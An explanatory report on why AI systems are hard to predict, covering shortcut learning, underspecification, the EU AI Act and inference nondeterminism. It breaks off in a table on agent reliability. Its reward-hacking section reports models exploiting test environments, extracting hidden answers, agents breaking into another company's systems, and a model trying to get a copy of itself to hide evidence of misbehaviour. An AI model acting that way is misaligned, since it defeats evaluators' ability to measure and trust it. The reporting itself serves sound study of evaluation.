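# Hidden risks in how AI systems decide, and the rules meant to make their operation predictable

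## What does it mean for an AI system to operate predictably?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces a prediction, a recommendation, a piece of content or a decision. Some AI systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. Many of those used in banks, hospitals and recruitment are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters, numbers that a computer has fitted to data. Nobody writes a learned system's decision mechanism, the computation that turns an input into an output, and often nobody can read it afterwards. The European Commission gives this as a reason for the European Union's AI law in its public guide, *AI Act*. It says that it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly.

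Predictability is how well an outsider can say in advance what a system will do, including when it will fail. The outsider may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or the person whose application the system will process.

### From examples to a decision

Suppose a small lender wants a formula that estimates whether an applicant will repay. It uses two inputs: yearly income in thousands of euros (I), and months since the last missed payment (M). M stops at 60, and applicants who have never missed a payment get the full 60. The formula first computes a score, then squeezes it into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1:

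z = a + b·I + c·M

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training means finding good values for a, b and c. The computer starts with arbitrary values, runs the formula on several thousand old loans whose outcomes the lender knows, and measures the error. A common measure adds up −log of the probability the formula gave to each actual outcome, so a confident mistake adds far more to the error than a less confident one. The computer then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the parameters stop changing. Suppose they settle at a = −2, b = 0.05 and c = 0.04.

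An applicant who earns €40,000 and last missed a payment 36 months ago gets z = −2 + 2 + 1.44 = 1.44, which gives p = 0.81. To turn this score into a decision, the lender has to choose a threshold, say 0.80, above which its software approves the loan. If the missed payment had been 30 months ago, p would be 0.77 and the software would refuse the loan. People chose the threshold by weighing bad loans against lost customers, but nobody chose the coefficients 0.05 and 0.04.

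A neural network computes its output in many stages. Each stage takes weighted sums of the previous stage's results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The network can have billions of parameters. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the final stage produces scores for words or fragments of words. The software picks the fragment with the highest score or draws one at random according to the scores, then runs the network again for the next fragment.

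### A rule to read and a model to test

Instead of training a model, the lender could have written a rule to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past twelve months or who wants to borrow more than four times their income. Anyone can use that rule to work out whether an imagined applicant would be refused, without running any software.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call a system of this sort hand-coded. They divide learned systems by whether experts can still inspect what training produced. Experts can do this with a glass-box system, such as the lender's formula or the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is the same type of formula with more inputs, and an auditor can look at its coefficients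 to see which variables raise a score. With a black-box system, such as a deep neural network, the owner can print out every parameter and still not understand how it reaches a decision. Auditors then have to feed in cases and observe the outputs, and any explanation of a single decision is an approximation.

The line between the two is blurry. As Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for a person to follow, and so can thousands of intersecting hand-written rules. The effects of a readable rule aren't always foreseeable either. The researchers give the example of a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. Reading the rule is enough to predict the outcome for a given applicant, but predicting its effect on a population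 also requires knowing who applies.

Even so, errors are much easier to find in a system built on written rules. Benefits platforms in several US states, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, typically failed because someone had coded a rule incorrectly or distorted the policy in coding it. A reviewer can find such an error by comparing the code with the policy, but can't do this with a black-box system because no line of its code states the rule.

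People choose black-box models mostly because these models perform better on images, free text and other data where simpler models struggle. Simpler models can also be less fair, because a tightly constrained model can most easily reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minority groups and unusual cases. A regulator who required readable models everywhere would be accepting some errors that a more complex model might avoid.

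### Repeatable, foreseeable, or able to signal failure

"Predictable" has at least three meanings, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

Repeatability means the same input gives the same output. The lender's formula is fully repeatable, but a chatbot that picks its words at random is not. Researchers have devised metrics for how far a given system falls short of full repeatability.

Foreseeability means that an outsider can predict how the system will behave in untested conditions. It is the most demanding of these properties, and computer scientists have proved limits on how far anyone can achieve it for programs in general.

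Failure signalling means the system gives a usable sign when it is likely to be wrong. It might report low confidence, decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

A system can be perfectly repeatable and still behave in ways nobody expected. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that has 300 inputs, including income and missed payments. It freezes the parameters and removes every source of randomness, so the same application always gets the same score. Then the lender opens its service to people who have just moved from abroad. They have no payment file, so the database stores the missing value as 0, which in the training data always meant that the applicant had missed a payment that month. The network consistently rejects the newcomers, including those who have never missed a payment.

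With the old formula, an auditor who knew about the zeros could have worked out on paper that a newcomer earning €40,000 with a spotless record would score 0.50 instead of the correct 0.92. With the network, somebody would have had to think of the case and test it, and none of the lender's test records included a newcomer. The error would also be hard to spot in the network's output, because it might return 0.04 for a newcomer, which looks exactly like a well-founded refusal.

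A system can also be foreseeable without being repeatable. Each roll of a die is unpredictable, but we know that it will show a number from one to six and how often each number will come up. A chatbot whose wording varies from run to run but stays within known limits is in that respect easier to regulate than the lender's network. For most regulatory purposes, repeatability is therefore the least important of these properties, although it is the easiest to demonstrate. Reliable failure signalling can partly make up for poor foreseeability, because a regulator need not anticipate every unusual case if the system refers such cases to a person.

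The more general an AI system is, the harder its behavior is to foresee. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can be used for so many tasks that its developer cannot test it on each one. New York City, for example, used models from outside suppliers to build its "MyCity" chatbot, which was meant to help business owners with local regulations. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the city had not tested the chatbot enough on those regulations, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agents, which are systems that use a model and tools to take a series of actions with limited human involvement, are also hard to predict. They do well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar, and it is hard to tell beforehand which tasks they will do well.

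### Surprises without a malfunction

A learned system can surprise its makers even when every part does what they specified, whereas in most engineering a surprise means that a part broke or the design was wrong. This can happen because the makers choose the data, the error measure and the training procedure, then check the average error on held-out examples. If that error is low, the system is considered to work as designed. But none of these steps determines how the system should treat a newcomer with no records.

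Amazon trained an experimental CV-screening tool on ten years of applications, and the tool marked down applications that referred to women's colleges or women's sports. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the bias arose from many weak signals in the historical data rather than from any single rule that an auditor could have located. The training had worked as designed by reproducing the patterns in past applications, and Amazon scrapped the tool.

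With hindsight, it is often right to call these design faults, since somebody should have noticed the zeros or thought harder about the old CVs. But this only helps if the developer had some way of noticing the problem beforehand, which is again a question of foreseeability.

European legislators define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", has varying levels of autonomy, and may keep adapting after release (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, 2024). Under that definition, it is normal for a system to arrive at its own way of producing outputs.

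### Audits and other tools

An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of a system or its developer against stated criteria. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, together with the processes around it, to undergo such a check. They distinguish it from transparency (whether information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how it reaches a decision). Both help an auditor, but a black-box system can still be auditable if its developer has kept records, logged its operation and given the auditor access.

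A company's own auditors can catch problems while an AI system is still in development, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors have more credibility, but if they examine the system only after its release, harm may have spread before anyone can correct it.

An audit judges a system "against stated criteria," so its result also depends on which criteria are chosen. An auditor who checked the lender's network for repeatability would pass it, and so would one who checked only that the paperwork was complete. A system can therefore pass a rigorous audit and still be unpredictable if the criteria don't cover how it behaves in new conditions.

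Regulators have other tools besides audits. They can make developers document how they built a system and what data they used. They can require tests, often as part of a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements. They can confine a system to an operational envelope, the stated conditions and limits within which it may operate. They can also require a fallback, the action the system takes to reach a safer state when it leaves the envelope or fails. They can decide which later changes need a new approval, and they can require in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting data on how the system performs after release. Some proposals go further and call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some even call for mathematical proof.

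### The EU AI Act

The most extensive law to use these tools is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are the next level and carry the heaviest duties. Systems at the third level have only disclosure duties, such as informing a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act classes all other systems as minimal risk and does not regulate them.

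An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness, so it would cover the lender's network. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and the high-risk rules apply to AI that is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, or is itself such a product.

Both routes depend on what a system is for, not how it makes decisions, so a credit model that experts can inspect may sit in the same tier as one that nobody can. Rystrøm and colleagues criticise risk tiers for this reason, because a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant can share a tier even though they differ in how far anyone can explain them and in where their biases come from. The legislators' choice is defensible because the harm from a wrong decision depends on the use,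 but the tier doesn't show how hard the system will be to predict or audit.

General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act treats them separately. It regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address what the Act calls systemic risks, which include cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the lender built its credit system on a language model, the rules for models would matter for the company that developed the model, and the rules for systems would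 matter for whoever provides the credit system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that are to oversee conformity assessment. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared. The new dates do not depend on when the remaining standards appear. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the legislators fixed the dates outright, so companies should not count on a further extension.

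| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; Commission powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The added ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
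| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

Under the amended text, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model that a bank introduces in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

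Enforcement has already begun for general-purpose models, though those on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office has had formal powers over providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Office prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and reserves its formal powers for cases where those prove insufficient.

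## What does a learned system base its decisions on?

A regulator who gets access to a model, as the EU's AI Office now can, will usually start by measuring how often its answers are right. The regulator can't tell from a high score which features of the input the answers depend on. Some models rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

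### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the classic medical example, a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They trained several kinds of model on past cases. One kind produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

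Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The hospital needed to know patients' risk before deciding on treatment, but the records showed how they fared after it. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

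Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the error. The asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care, so a model that rated them as low risk predicted their outcomes correctly. A model that treated asthma as a risk factor would probably have scored slightly worse.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula the lender used in the previous section. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still refused to try the networks on real patients, because they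 had found the asthma problem by reading the rules and had no comparable way to find other problems in the networks. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same mistake about asthma but let them correct it by changing one coefficient.

Someone could have found the asthma error in a network by running each patient through it twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the results. But as with the lender's newcomers, someone has to think of the test first. A readable model also shows the terms that nobody thought to test.

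Caruana and colleagues demonstrated this on the records of 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can view each term as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, a black-box method. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early, aggressive care explains the last two as well. The data also contained the same kind of zero as the lender's database. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was recorded as 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

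Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial purposes, since an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatments. An auditor can't identify a shortcut without knowing what decision the model will inform.

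### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

A network that classifies images has no list of terms that a person can read. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied such networks in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) or Indiana University's network (1.0%).

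A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from identified the NIH and Mount Sinai images with more than 99.9% accuracy. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The hospital is a strong predictor of pneumonia in these data, and ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set. A network trained to detect pneumonia at both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

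Differences between the patients might also explain that drop. To isolate the effect of the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients. Each group had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
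|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Widening the difference in pneumonia rates between the two original hospitals raised the networks' test scores at those hospitals and lowered them in Indiana, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but they all show the same trend. A buyer who compared these networks by their test scores at the original hospitals would have picked the worst one for use elsewhere.

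Testing at a new hospital exposes this shortcut, but it can miss one that exists everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a drain. A network that detects drains could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Shortcuts in newer medical models

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They attached small classifiers at 17 points in its image network to track its confidence from stage to stage. The final classifier recognised collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.840 when a drain was present and 0.812 without one. An older network had scored 0.940 and 0.770 on images from the same NIH collection. MedCLIP's confidence jumped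 in the late stages, where earlier experiments with artificial marks had found reliance on small local objects.

Pedersen and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcut learning, but the evidence is weak. The gap in AUC is small, and three of the five images they checked themselves were labelled "no drain" but contained a drain.

A more direct test is to edit an image and see whether the diagnosis changes. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that does this with real chest X-rays, and the results indicate that state-of-the-art models for several diseases may use shortcuts. The tool's developers suspect this happens because a model that learns many diagnoses together may treat one condition as a stand-in for another that often accompanies it, a cause unrelated to hospitals.

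A model can also carry information about the hospital without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point in a review that covers UNI, a general model for tissue images. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's internal features with an AUC of 0.948. After a researcher filtered the features, this AUC fell to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Recent medical models thus still contain information they could use as a shortcut, and some probably do use it. But few of these results show how much a given diagnosis depends on it.

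### Many models with the same score

The asthma error was in the data, so any model that fitted the records well would tend to reproduce it. Underspecification is a different problem, in which many models are consistent with the same training data and test scores, but some would behave well in use and others badly. The developer can't tell which one training has produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) set out this argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

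Let P be the distribution from which the training data come, and F the set of models that the training procedure could return. The risk of a model f is its expected error on P:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer and ℓ is the error measure. A held-out test estimates this risk. The models that come within a small margin ε of the lowest risk form the set

F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ min R_P + ε }

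A training procedure is underspecified if F* has many members. Let Q be the distribution of cases on which the model is used. The developer selects and validates a model by its risk on P, which is nearly the same for every member of F*, so nothing in the procedure favours a member with a low risk on Q, even if F* contains one. Which member the procedure produces depends on choices that leave the risk on P unchanged, such as the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting parameters. If the risk on Q varies widely within F*, the held-out score is a poor guide to a model's risk on Q.

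D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·I·S/N − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β and D separately.

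Suppose a town of 100,000 people sees infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. So does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the epidemic starts from a handful of cases, the share of people infected at its peak is

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

About 30,000 people are ill at the peak if βD = 3, and about 4,500 if βD = 1.4. Testing the models on held-back early case counts would not show which is right, since both predict those counts equally well. Doctors who know how long patients stay infectious could tell which is right, but that knowledge comes from outside the training data.

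The researchers found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on the standard test hardly predicted its accuracy on these images. In another experiment, they trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth type.

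Underspecification also affects how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of the language model BERT that rate how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. An employer who retrained such a model with a new random seed could get a noticeably more stereotyped one, and the usual accuracy test would not reveal it.

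### Goals learned from rewards

Many systems also learn by reinforcement learning. The system takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the system's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The developer chooses the reward, but the system may come to pursue a proxy objective, a goal that matched the intended one in training but can differ from it later.

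*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places. The trained player still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, as if its goal was to move right.

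The reward had been correct throughout, but moving right earned all of it in every training level and was probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn proxies instead of the real goal because proxies often depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

It can be hard to predict which proxy a system will learn. In a maze game, researchers trained an AI player to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape, though nothing in the reward specified this.

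Retraining with new random seeds exposes underspecification but doesn't help much here, because the players learned the same wrong goals across several seeds. A system that keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal can also do more damage than one that stops working.

### Reward hacking

The CoinRun reward measured the right thing, but in many real tasks the reward has gaps. A model can then learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that this happens because developers have to compress complicated human aims into a single number or a pass-or-fail check, which inevitably leaves things out. A programming task might count as solved when the code passes a set of automated tests, so a model can earn the reward by finding out which outputs the tests check for.

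Developers have relied heavily on such checkable rewards to improve reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the CheatBench benchmark to measure the side effects. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the behaviours of concern include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work, both much milder than the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when agents broke into another company's systems. The probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

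The security company Gray Swan also tests for reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the company found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Both tests find large differences between models, but their cheating rates for Opus 5.5 differ. The rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating.

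### One model, three measurements

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

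In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

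| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do and puts the estimate far beyond the longest tasks in the test. Leaving them out would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

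METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A benchmark score reflects what a model can do, how it goes about the task and how the evaluator treats rule-breaking. If a regulator set a legal threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall above or below it depending on the scoring rule. Any such threshold would have to specify how cheating is scored, and developers would have an interest in that choice.

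Performance on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. In November 2026, METR's researchers published results from a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly on tasks where software can check the answer. But when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

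### Would larger and more varied training data help?

These faults may come from narrow data and fade as developers train on more of the world. CoinRun offers good evidence for this, as Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which players trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The X-ray experiment also supports this view, since the gap between familiar and new hospitals almost vanished when both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

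In each of these cases, however, the researchers knew which cue to vary. They moved the coin because they suspected its position mattered. In a maze game where the reward was always near one corner, players kept heading for the corner until the researchers had spread the reward over a fairly large area. A developer who doesn't know the relevant cue may add a lot of data without varying that cue. Records from a thousand more hospitals would not correct the asthma error if those hospitals all sent asthma patients to intensive care.

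Adding data can also raise the test score by more than it improves the model. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on only one, so the extra data probably helped, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. But its score at the familiar hospitals rose to 0.931, largely because it could now use the difference between them, and that figure badly overstated its performance elsewhere. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on richer X-ray collections than earlier studies had used, but accuracy was still poor on images from new sources.

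Evidence is mixed on whether scale reduces underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image test with a larger network first trained on far more photographs. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy rose from 19.7% to 55.5%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, accuracy also rose sharply, but the standard deviation grew from 0.8 to 1.9 points. On both kinds of image, differences between training runs remained many times larger than on the standard test.

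Scale has not removed reward hacking either, since some of the most capable models cheat often. The wide range of rates suggests that developers can reduce it, but a low rate is hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might simply have learned to avoid detection.

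## Why can the same request produce different decisions?

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot twice about the same refund may get two different answers, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. Some of this variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from rounding and from how busy the provider's computers are.

### Deliberate randomness

To choose each token (a word or a fragment of one), a chatbot's software turns the language model's scores z into probabilities and draws at random:

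P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model that answers "approve" or "refuse", and the two words score 2 and 1 for one applicant. At T = 1, the probability of approval is 0.73, so two identical applications would get different decisions about 39% of the time. At T = 0.5, the probability of approval rises to 0.88. At T = 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

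Random variation is useful for brainstorming but hard to defend in a credit decision. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always eliminate it, and users don't always have that option. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores temperature settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store most numbers in a neural network with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, uses a format that keeps three digits as an example. In that format, the computer has to round the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 from 1,253.4 to 1,250.

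Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. If the computer adds 23.4 to 1,230 twice, it gets 1,250 and then 1,270. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 46.8 and then adds 1,230, it gets 1,280. Real formats keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they still occur. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, the computer produced 102 different totals.

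More precise formats reduce the errors, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they can't guarantee identical results. The errors are usually harmless because the highest-scoring token stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a tiny error can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can diverge.

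### Other people's requests

Rounding alone doesn't explain why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order the second time. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models, and the results were identical. This counts against the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

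The post attributes the differences to batch size instead. A server groups requests from different users into batches because a GPU works most efficiently on many at once. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't see or control.

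Mixture-of-experts models can be affected in a second way. In these models, only some parts of the network process each token, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

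Both versions of that sentence are true, but a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding on a loan could reach a near-tie at any of a thousand tokens, and some of those near-ties could affect the decision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that batch size, the type and number of GPUs, and numerical precision can all change the wording and accuracy of reasoning models' answers at temperature zero.

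### The price of identical answers

The remedy is batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is processing. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines' server needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the extra time to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead" for the Chinese developer's own batch-invariant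 kernels. A provider can also limit the slowdown to where it matters. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at full speed, checks it with a fixed order of additions and redoes any part that doesn't match.

A provider that refuses to offer repeatable answers can therefore no longer claim that they are technically impossible. But the guarantee covers only a fixed combination of model, software and hardware, and it can fail even then. In the experiments in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a repeated run on one type of Nvidia chip matched exactly at only 30% of positions, even with the standard deterministic setting on. The researchers traced the problem to a single software library, and the runs matched completely once they disabled it.

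### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent calls tools and takes many steps, so it has more opportunities to vary than a chatbot that writes one answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for simulated airline customers. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

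The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
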